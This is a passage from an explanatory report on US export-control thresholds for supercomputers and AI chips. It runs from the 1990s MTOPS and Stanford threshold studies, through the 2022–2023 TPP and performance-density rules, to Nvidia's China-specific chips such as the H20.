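| 256 such servers linked by Ethernet | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Cray X1E | 1,024 | 18.4 | 16.6 |

The Ethernet cluster and the XT3 have the same processors and the same total peak performance, but the XT3's rating is 256 times higher because exporters add up processors only if specially designed hardware connects them. The XT3 is better at programs whose processors constantly exchange data, but the two would perform about equally on a job that divides into independent pieces. APP therefore concentrated controls on specialised machines that a government could still trace, and left clusters on standard networks outside the threshold, as MTOPS had done.

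The first APP threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which an XT3 with 481 processors would exceed. Wassenaar members had raised it to 70 weighted teraflops by 2021, and this is probably still the general threshold for computers in 2026. A machine without vector processors reaches it at a peak of about 233 teraflops, roughly a million times the peak of the X-MP/14 that India received.

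## The 1995 Stanford study: setting a threshold from evidence

The government based its 1996 thresholds largely on a study it had commissioned from Stanford University in 1995. Early that year, a group of agencies under the National Security Council wanted the supercomputer arrangement assessed in time for that year's talks with Japan. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the study, and Commerce funded it. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), developed a method that officials could repeat with new data. Goodman had chaired the National Academies subpanel that proposed tying the threshold to the computer market. The new method also took account of how much computing particular military tasks need.

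### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that a performance threshold is justified only if three premises hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computing, and nobody can solve them properly without it.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
3. Governments can effectively control the computers that the problems require.

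Controls have no purpose if slower computers are good enough for every important problem, or if the countries of concern cannot use the results. For example, a country gains little from designing an advanced fighter on a supercomputer if its industry cannot build the aircraft. Even desirable controls will fail if buyers can easily get the computers anyway.

*Building on the Basics* argued that all three premises had held during the Cold War. To test whether they still did, it derived two numbers, one for what governments could control and one for what military work required.

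### The lower bound

The lower bound is the rating of the fastest computer that Western governments cannot keep from countries of concern. This is either a Western computer that sells too widely for anyone to track or one that those countries already have, whether built or imported, whichever is faster. The study excludes single machines under a safeguard plan, such as the Cray at India's weather centre.

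Personal computers were clearly uncontrollable and traditional supercomputers clearly controllable. The authors admitted that finding the boundary between them was partly subjective. GAO lists the six factors they used:

- computing power
- ease of upgrading
- physical size
- the number of units made and sold
- whether the manufacturer sells directly or through resellers
- the cost of an entry-level system

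The Stanford study also assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after about two years of open sales. By then owners would be replacing it with newer models, and the manufacturer might not know where the old ones went.

*Building on the Basics* argued, as the National Academies subpanel did, that trying to control computers below this bound would burden exporters and make the remaining controls less credible.

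### The upper bound

To find out how much computing power military work required, the Stanford researchers asked people who did the work to name the least powerful computer they could manage with. They then looked up each computer's rating in MTOPS.

How much computing power a task requires often depends on how long the user can wait. Suppose an intelligence agency has to break a code within 24 hours for the message to be useful, and a computer of 5,000 MTOPS takes 48 hours. If the work divides perfectly among processors, the agency needs at least 10,000 MTOPS. Aircraft designers can wait longer, but they work much better if results are ready the next morning.

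This minimum can be far below the speed of the computers that people use. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1995, export controls could not effectively restrict even much faster computers, so a threshold could not deny another country the computing power for a similar design, even if American designers had moved on to faster machines.

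The minimum performance needed to solve a problem of a given size falls as programmers improve their methods, but faster computers make new applications possible at the top of the range.

The upper bound is the performance required by the least demanding application that still needs a computer whose export can be controlled. A higher threshold would let computers powerful enough for that application be exported without a license.

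### Choosing between the bounds

Suppose the lower bound is 4,500 MTOPS and there are five important applications, which need 1,000, 3,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000 MTOPS. Controls cannot prevent the first two, which need less than the lower bound. The upper bound is therefore 7,000, and any threshold between 4,500 and 7,000 protects the other three.

A government that wants to control every computer it can will set the threshold at 4,500. One that cares only about the applications will set it just under 7,000, which frees more computers for export without giving up control of any application.

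A government might also consider sales. If many customers wanted computers of 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, it could set the threshold just under 10,000 and give up control over the application that required 7,000. The study described this option but did not weigh security against trade. It warned against setting a threshold just above a cluster of applications, because that would give up control over many of them at once.

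The method can also show that no valid threshold exists. In the example, this would happen if computers of 20,000 MTOPS became uncontrollable before any more demanding application appeared. It could also happen if manufacturers started building their fastest computers from ordinary parts, since the fastest machine on sale would then be little better than what anyone could assemble.

### The results for 1995

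Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 (GAO gives 7,000) by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The 1995 Stanford study found a cluster of American military research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another cluster, starting at about 10,000, consisted of military operations such as battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and weather forecasts precise enough for commanders to use.

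A valid threshold therefore existed in mid-1995, between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that this range would close within about two years and that the next would run from 7,500 to 10,000. By 2000, it projected, the lower bound would have passed the start of both clusters. The government set its threshold for civilian buyers in China, Russia and India at 7,000, the top of the 1995 range. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months, but that threshold stayed in force for four years.

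McLoughlin and Fergusson drew on this study and its 1998 successor for a table of military applications. The last column below compares four rows from their table with the 1995 forecast.

| Application | Computing needed (MTOPS) | When uncontrollable computers would reach this level |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a strike aircraft; some sensors for detecting submarines | 4,000 to 6,000 | 1995 to 1997 |
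| Modelling the seabed in shallow water for submarine design | 8,000 to 9,000 | Between 1997 and 2000 |
| Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500 to 17,500 | About 2000 |
| Three-dimensional and shock simulations for nuclear weapons | 46,000 to 76,000 | After 2000 |

The requirements are approximate. The 1995 study places military weather forecasting in the cluster that starts at about 10,000 MTOPS, but McLoughlin and Fergusson's table gives 20,000 to 22,000 for weather forecasting. A more detailed forecast needs more computing, so the minimum depends on how good a forecast the user wants.

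The researchers had about three months for the study and said they could not review the applications comprehensively. They used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, whose data were less precise and consistent than they would have liked. Still, they conjectured that most national security applications could already run on computers whose export could not be controlled, or would be able to by 2000. They also warned that MTOPS did not measure what some applications needed most. A military command system, for example, depends heavily on communication between computers.

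### GAO's criticisms and the replies

In 1998 GAO criticised both the study and the government's use of it. Its first objection was that the study had not shown that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had not estimated the cost of controlling them, and its cut-offs were vague. The number of units at which a model might become hard to track, for example, ranged from 200 to several thousand.

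The study's definition of uncontrollability was also open to dispute, because it depended on both how difficult computers were to track and how much government and industry were willing to pay to track them. Senator Thad Cochran asked about this at a hearing in September 1998, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Harold Johnson of GAO agreed that if nobody wanted to spend anything, computers would be uncontrollable by that definition. The lower bound therefore depends partly on a choice about how much to spend on enforcement.

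The authors told GAO they had enough information for their theoretical approach. According to Jeffrey Phillips of GAO, they were less sure of their definition and admitted they had not fully applied it to the 4,000 to 5,000 range. This account of a private discussion comes from their critics. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said companies had given the authors confidential sales data they could not publish. This may explain the missing evidence, but it also means outsiders could not check the conclusion.

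Reinsch argued that the market had since proved the study right, and that this was the best empirical evidence available. GAO's export figures allow a rough check. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 1,060 computers rated from 3,000 to just under 5,000 MTOPS, 268 from 5,000 to just under 7,000, and 157 from 7,000 to just under 10,000. Sales within the United States would raise these totals. If tracking becomes difficult between 200 and several thousand units, the study's estimate for 1995 looks plausible, but its forecast that 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997 looks premature. Reinsch testified a year later that companies had sold a few thousand computers of 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS, which suggests that the forecast was only slightly early.

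The Bureau of Export Administration had also declared the predictions correct in a May 1998 press release, but it described them as saying that computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That was much easier to meet than the authors' actual forecast of 7,500 MTOPS.

Reinsch also said that GAO had asked "the wrong question" by looking for foreign companies that could supply comparable computers in quantity. A Chinese weapons programme might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten, and could buy them second-hand. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel selling used computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. Whether a buyer can get a few machines is the more relevant test for a weapons programme, but the websites were weak evidence for a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS because Reinsch did not say how many of the computers came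 close to that speed.

GAO's second criticism was that the study had not assessed the premise that countries of concern could pursue the applications. Johnson called this the study's most important limitation. The government had asked the authors to make this assessment, but they covered only American uses because, Goodman said, the government had not collected enough data on other countries. They had acknowledged the omission and recommended further work. The Defense Department replied that it had considered the security risks in 1995 and identified many military applications. GAO answered that these were American applications too, and that it had found no document assessing how particular countries might use the computers.

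The omission weakens the upper bound. An American laboratory may say it needs 10,000 MTOPS because it wants a detailed answer overnight, while a foreign one may accept a rougher answer after a week on a slower computer. A foreign laboratory may also lack the data or expertise to use even the faster machine.

At the hearing, Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security. Johnson wanted the opposite order. Reinsch said that exporting personal computers harmed security, since they could be used to design a nuclear weapon, but that the government could do little about it. His order makes sense for computers below the lower bound, where controls would not work whatever a security assessment found. Above that bound, the right threshold depends on what other countries could do with the computers, which the government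 had not studied.

Reinsch also questioned how much military work needed fast computers. He said that the United States had built the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in its arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO pointed out that the Defense Department listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. The two positions are compatible, because a faster computer can improve a weapon without being essential to it. But the study's first premise requires that the work be impossible or much worse without the computer.

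GAO's third criticism was of the government, not the study. The 1996 rule required a licence for computer sales to military buyers in China, Russia and India starting at 2,000 MTOPS, even though the study had described much faster computers as uncontrollable. Officials told GAO that they had chosen 2,000 "to be conservative" and that no minutes of the interagency meetings existed.

There is a reasonable case for a lower military threshold, although the officials did not document one. The government can enforce it by forbidding American companies to sell a 2,000-MTOPS computer to a known weapons laboratory, without having to track every such computer. The laboratory might still get one through a reseller, but with more trouble and without the manufacturer's help. However, this reasoning does not explain why the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS rather than 1,000 or 3,000.

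### The Energy Department's study of nuclear uses

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risks of exporting computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia. The Energy Department finished its study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, almost two and a half years after the new thresholds took effect. Defense had not finished its study by September. According to GAO, the government had by then identified how particular countries might use the computers, and at what speeds, only for nuclear weapons.

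Because the value of a faster computer depended on the weapon's complexity and the available test data, the Energy Department's conclusions differed by country, as GAO reports:

| Country | Effect of faster computers |
|---|---|
| China | The greatest potential gain, especially under a ban on nuclear tests |
| Russia | A smaller gain because of its long testing experience, but more confidence in the reliability of its warheads |
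| India and Pakistan | Better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests in May 1998 |
| A new nuclear state | Little need for them, because a personal computer is adequate for a simple weapon |

These findings show that no single minimum for nuclear weapons design applies to every country. India's tests increased the military value of a 2,000 MTOPS computer to Indian weapons designers within a month, although neither the computer nor its rating had changed. An upper bound for nuclear work would therefore need a separate estimate for each country, and a new one after every series of tests.

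The findings would not necessarily have led to lower thresholds in 1996. If computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, the government could not have kept India and Pakistan from getting machines in the useful range. The conclusion about China was a stronger reason for caution, but GAO's account does not give the performance level at which the gain would begin.

Some of this information was available before the 1995 decision. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered material on how countries of concern could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, or to improve them without testing. The Commerce Department said that the officials who made the decision never received this material, and that people within the Energy Department disagreed about how much the computers would help. GAO found no dissent in the Energy Department's official study.

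### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), two of the original authors and a new colleague, repeated the analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They examined whether the same three premises still held and concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

It was difficult to find applications that strongly satisfied all three premises. Designing a first nuclear weapon, for example, matters greatly to national security and is within reach of some countries of concern, but it does not require a computer that governments can control. Simulating an advanced warhead in detail may require one, but only a few countries have the test data to make good use of such a simulation.

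The study also found that computers were becoming cheaper, smaller and easier to connect. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, the study listed dependence on the manufacturer's support, the variety of computer designs and the ease of expansion among the factors that determined which computers a government could control.

To deal with expansion, the study discussed having licensing officials rate a computer at the highest performance it could reach, rather than at its performance when it left the factory. Suppose a manufacturer sells a computer with four processors of 500 MTOPS each and room for twelve more. Under the 75 per cent rule, its rating is 1,625 MTOPS as sold and 6,125 MTOPS when full. Rated as sold, it could go to a Chinese weapons laboratory without crossing the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but if it were rated as full, the exporter would need a licence.

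GAO saw this as a way to make such computers controllable again and recommended that the government evaluate it. It also suggested physically modifying exported computers to prevent upgrades beyond the permitted level. Neither measure would stop a buyer from linking separate computers, which the study identified as another increasingly common way to solve large problems.

Georgia Tech's entry for the 1998 study describes it as much of the basis for the major 1999 changes to the controls. The study still could not test the second premise properly, because the government had provided little information about which countries could use fast computers for which military applications.

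## The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Adjusted peak performance counts only 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor measure of how good a chip is at AI. On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a rule with a new kind of threshold, which applied to individual chips and also counted arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The older threshold stayed in force for whole computers, and a large computer could exceed both.

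### The purpose of the 2022 rule

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI to monitor its citizens.

The rule covered every buyer in China. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China was removing the barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces, and BIS argued that this made it harder to tell which exports would be used in weapons work. Exporters were supposed to separate civilian buyers from military ones under the 1996 computer rule, but they often could not. BIS now reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made with American technology, including Chinese-designed chips. This let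 the United States restrict foreign suppliers without negotiating an arrangement like the one with Japan in 1984.

Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that the government no longer sought only a relative advantage in such technologies, but "as large of a lead as possible". This aim gave officials a reason to leave a threshold unchanged. In the 1990s they had raised thresholds repeatedly to keep ordinary computers free of controls. If a threshold stays the same while American chips improve, the gap between the chips available to American and Chinese buyers grows, as the new policy intended.

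### Two conditions

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

1. It could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or the equivalent at another length.
2. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory chips.

*Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) lists the two conditions as alternatives, but Kendler made clear that a chip had to meet both.

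The largest AI models are too big to train on one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. These chips have to keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic. *Where the Chips Fall*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the two conditions to this reasoning. The second condition also kept the rule narrow by sparing fast chips that mostly work alone, such as those in gaming computers. Kendler said the government wanted the least possible effect on commerce.

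Both thresholds closely match Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 4 per cent above the first threshold, and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes per second, the second threshold. Weeks before the rule, Nvidia and AMD had said publicly that they needed licences to sell the A100 and three other chips to China. BIS seems to have started with particular products and then set thresholds to cover them and anything comparable.

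### The A800 and H800

A designer could avoid the licence requirement by making a chip that did not meet one of the two conditions. Nvidia kept the processing power of its two best chips and slowed their links to other chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | Required |
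| A800 | 312 | 400 | Not required |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | Required |
| H800 | 989 | 300 or 400 | Not required |

CSIS puts the speed of the H800's links at 300 gigabytes per second, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its models on H800s, puts it at 400, both well below the threshold. The H800 needed no licence, even though it calculated three times as fast as the A100, which needed one.

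Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside the Chinese versions as basically identical to the originals. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit speed, which made it worse for physical simulation but hardly affected AI work.

How much the slower links delay training depends on the program. Suppose one step of training takes 100 milliseconds on a group of A100s, 90 for calculation and 10 for exchanging results. The exchange takes 15 milliseconds on A800s, so the whole step takes 105, or 5 per cent longer. If the exchange took half of the original 100 milliseconds, the step would take 125 on A800s. Programmers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is travelling. The A800 was therefore somewhat worse than the A100 for training large models, but still useful.

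### The October 2023 revision

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect condition. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it controlled, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

CSIS adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or sell chips with adjustable speeds. The point about adjustable speeds is weak, because the 2022 rule already covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia sold the A800 openly as a chip with slower links, so it didn't need to hide anything.

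Gupta and Reddie had pointed out another weakness a month before the revision. The American company Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer. The chip has hundreds of thousands of processing cores and 40 gigabytes of fast memory. When a whole calculation fits on one chip, the speed of its links to other chips hardly matters. They wrote that Cerebras could export this chip without a licence, although it could compete with an Nvidia GPU on some AI work.

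From 17 November 2023, any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more was subject to the control, regardless of its interconnect speed. The processing threshold was the same as in 2022, since 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,800. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the interconnect condition, but the revised criteria do not contain it.

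BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It applied a presumption of approval to licence applications for most of these countries.

BIS still considered link speed as a possible basis for a future exemption. It asked industry whether it could build chips that buyers could not link in large numbers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips would communicate freely with one another but exchange no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside the group, and tamper-proof circuits would enforce the limit. A buyer could train small or medium-sized models on such a product but not the largest ones.

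### How to calculate TPP

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

An AI chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total in one step. One exporter might count this step as one operation and another as two. The 2022 rule did not define an "operation", and BIS agreed with a commenter that this made the calculation ambiguous. The A100 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second. Counting each step as one operation would give the chip a rating of 2,496, about half the threshold, while counting each as two would give 4,992. The TPP formula removes this ambiguity by counting the steps and always doubling the total.

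Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip can usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long, so without this factor its rating would double if the exporter quoted its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed. In this table, which uses Nvidia's published speeds, the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds give the same rating.

| Chip | Bit length | Multiply-and-add steps per second (trillions) | TPP |
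|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 156 | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 |
| A100 | 8 | 312 | 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992 |
| H100 | 16 | 494.7 | 2 × 494.7 × 16 = 15,830 |
| H100 | 8 | 989.4 | 2 × 989.4 × 8 = 15,830 |

If a chip's ratings differ between number lengths, the highest is its TPP. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a rating of 36,000, and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a rating of 56,000. The calculation leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, which can double the advertised figure.

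TPP is a peak rating, like MTOPS, and it doesn't account for memory. Gupta and Reddie note that transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, do little arithmetic relative to the amount of data they fetch. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore run a chatbot at very different speeds.

### Performance density and the lower tier

A limit on each chip's TPP would leave buyers free to combine smaller chips. To prevent this, BIS added a second measure:

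Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 divided by 826, or 6.0. The H100 has an area of 814 and a density of 19.4. The revised rule combined the two measures in two tiers.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
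| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The lower TPP threshold of 1,600 applies only to chips that also meet a minimum performance density, although CSIS describes the revision as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

If a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under the main threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall in the upper tier. With ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and escape both tiers. A buyer would then need ten chips to replace one H100 and would lose some performance in linking them. The density measure makes this workaround harder but does not rule it out.

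Exporters could sell lower-tier chips to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They had to notify BIS before shipping, and BIS had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse it. The exception did not cover military buyers. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. Chips for uses outside data centres, such as gaming, were exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Exporters could sell those above 4,800 under the same exception.

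Chipmakers could still design chips to stay within the new limits. A chip with a TPP of 2,390 and an area of 800 square millimetres, for example, has a density of about 3.0 and falls outside both tiers. Nvidia's H20 was a chip of this kind.

### How quickly hardware passes 4,800

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62.3 per cent a year. The best chip of each year improved slightly faster, by 68.7 per cent a year. The A100 of 2020 was just above the 4,800 threshold. The B300 of 2025 reached almost twelve times that threshold, although some of the increase comes from the use of 4-bit numbers.

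If the threshold had risen by 62.3 per cent a year from October 2022, it would have reached about 23,000 by January 2026. BIS left the licence requirement unchanged, but that month it relaxed its review of chips below 21,000. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) places that limit at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

The same growth rates give an estimate of when less powerful products will reach a TPP of 4,800. Reaching it from 1,200 takes two doublings, or 2.9 years at the rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. That rate may be too fast for ordinary products. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, found growth of 36 per cent a year in a more varied group of 170 devices.

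| TPP of today's model | Years to reach 4,800 at 62.3 per cent a year | Years at 36 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 1,200 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 2,400 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Nvidia's top gaming cards offer a check on this estimate. The RTX 3090, released in September 2020, has a TPP of about 2,270 based on Nvidia's published speeds. At the two growth rates, its successor would pass 4,800 after 1.5 to 2.4 years. The RTX 4090 arrived after 2.1 years with a TPP of about 5,290.

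The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale in the month the first rule took effect, but that rule did not cover it because it lacked a fast interconnect. About a year later, in 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect condition, which brought the card under a rule about military AI. Nvidia then disabled part of the chip to make a version for China, the RTX 4090D. Both the change in the rule and the growth in hardware performance led to the card being controlled.

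### General-purpose processors under the rule

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that some general-purpose processors, or CPUs, had also crossed the thresholds. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence for China. Another 13, from Intel's Xeon line for data centres, fell in the lower tier. BIS probably did not intend this, because it had not listed CPUs among the kinds of chip it meant to control.

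CPUs are reaching the thresholds because manufacturers are adding circuits that multiply tables of numbers. A hypothetical processor with 64 cores, each running at 2.9 billion cycles per second and completing 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per cycle, would perform about 380 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that figure, in trillions, by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 3,040. Without these circuits, each core might complete 256 operations per cycle, and the TPP would be 380. CSET expects Intel and AMD to disable the circuits in versions for China if BIS keeps export controls on CPUs.

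CPU manufacturers rarely publish the speeds used in the TPP formula, and many list two clock speeds, a guaranteed one and a faster one for favourable conditions. If the processor in the example has a guaranteed speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 1,990. A large processor could fall in the lower tier at one clock speed and outside both tiers at the other. The rule requires the highest speed theoretically possible, but CSET found that BIS had not said which clock speed this meant for a CPU.

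CSET saw drawbacks to both exempting and controlling CPUs. Exempting them would give China more chips for running AI models, freeing its scarce AI chips for training new ones. Controlling them might push Chinese customers towards domestic processors and away from suppliers such as Intel, which earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

### The case for a fixed number and the case against it

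BIS defended its measure mainly on the grounds that exporters could apply it. It said that TPP rested on "clear, objective criteria", and it simplified the calculation instead of publishing a guide to a complicated one. When an exporter asked how the government defined AI, Kendler answered that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and did not need a definition. Officials can check a chip's TPP against its specifications. BIS also promised to review the controls regularly and accepted that specific parameters might need to change.

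A clear threshold also lets designers build chips that fall just below it. Nvidia's A800 and H800 complied with the 2022 rule, but the government banned them a year later because it considered them still too useful for AI work. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, criticised Nvidia for this approach. CSIS quotes her warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". Such a threat may discourage these designs, but it also removes much of the certainty that a published threshold is supposed to give exporters.

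Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that static thresholds soon become outdated and force the government to keep rewriting its rules. Gupta and Reddie proposed that the Commerce Department update the thresholds every two years and reconsider what they measure every five. They also wanted it to draw on MLPerf, a set of tests in which chips run real AI models. These tests would come closer to measuring what a buyer can do with a chip. But the results also depend on software, so they could change after the sale, and companies would have more to dispute.

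The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed letting American companies sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best it could make in commercially significant numbers, so the threshold would rise as China's own industry improved. It also proposed that the government limit China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The threshold resembles the lower bound in the 1995 Stanford study, which rose as countries of concern acquired faster computers of their own. Designers would still build chips to fit the limit, but these would add little to what Chinese buyers could already get at home. The threshold would be difficult to set because, although anyone can calculate the TPP of an American chip from its specifications, officials would have to estimate how many advanced chips Chinese factories could produce.

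## The H20 and the H200: chips sold to China below the line

After the October 2023 revision, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits, so the chip needed no licence when sales in China began in 2024. It performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. If it has the same area as the H100, its performance density is about 2.9, which is also below the limit for a chip with that TPP.

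Nvidia cut the processing power, which the rule limited, but gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which the rule ignored.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,830 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 119% |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

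*Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs* puts the loss of processing power at 28 per cent, but the published speeds of the two chips imply a loss of 85 per cent.

### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, sit in memory next to the processor. To produce one token, the processor has to fetch the weights and use each in one multiplication and one addition. It then has to fetch them all again for the next token, because it has no room to keep them and cannot start on a token until the previous one is finished.

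Suppose one person is using a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all.

1. Fetching the weights takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or 20.9 milliseconds, on an H100. On an H20 it takes 17.5.
2. The arithmetic comes to 140 billion operations. It takes 0.07 milliseconds on an H100 and 0.47 on an H20.
3. A chip can calculate while it fetches, so the slower of the two steps sets the pace. The H100 produces about 48 tokens per second and the H20 about 57.

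In this example, the H100's processor is idle more than 99 per cent of the time, so having a much weaker processor does not slow the H20 down. The H20's 19 per cent lead is close to the 20 per cent that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports for inference (running a trained model).

The H20's lead disappears when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for everyone. With 44 users, the H20's arithmetic takes 20.9 milliseconds and the two chips tie. With 200 users, the H100 is about four and a half times faster. But the chip also has to store and fetch a record of each user's conversation. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a model of this size leaves the H100 little room for these records, which limits how many people it can serve at a time.

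Processing power matters more when the model reads a prompt, because the chip can work on all the tokens at once. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 0.14 seconds of arithmetic on an H100 and 0.95 seconds on an H20. Training also depends mainly on processing power, so it could take nearly seven times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s.

### The case against the threshold, and Nvidia's reply

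In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that the controls dated from a time when inference played little part in developing frontier models. Developers had since started using trained models to write training data for new ones. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and they let models reason at length before answering. All three involve generating many tokens, so TPP was the wrong measure for a growing share of the work.

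The institute proposed that BIS either add a threshold for memory bandwidth or control any data-centre chip that came with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips. BIS had restricted sales of this memory as a separate component since December 2024, but a Chinese buyer could still get it as part of an H20.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The institute argued that these orders probably broke an end-use control that bans the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within about 1,200 cubic metres. The institute calculated that 2,700 H20s would reach that speed, based on the chip's 74 trillion operations per second in a shortened number format. At the chip's full 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, it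 would take about 4,500. Either way, the buyers could have obeyed the rule only by spreading the chips over hundreds of small data centres.

Nvidia replied with arguments about the market, which left unanswered the objection that a chip with a low TPP can generate text faster than a banned one. Fortune (2025) reports the complaint that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

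### An unpublished threshold

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer.

BIS imposed the requirement through private letters to individual manufacturers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach*. The limits became public only through press reports. TrendForce gives them as 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for a chip's other connections and 1,700 for the two combined. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) gives 1,100 for memory, perhaps mistakenly using the limit for other connections.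 The H20's memory bandwidth was far above both figures. In December 2025 the published regulations still did not mention memory bandwidth, so an exporter who had not received a letter could not check a chip against the limits.

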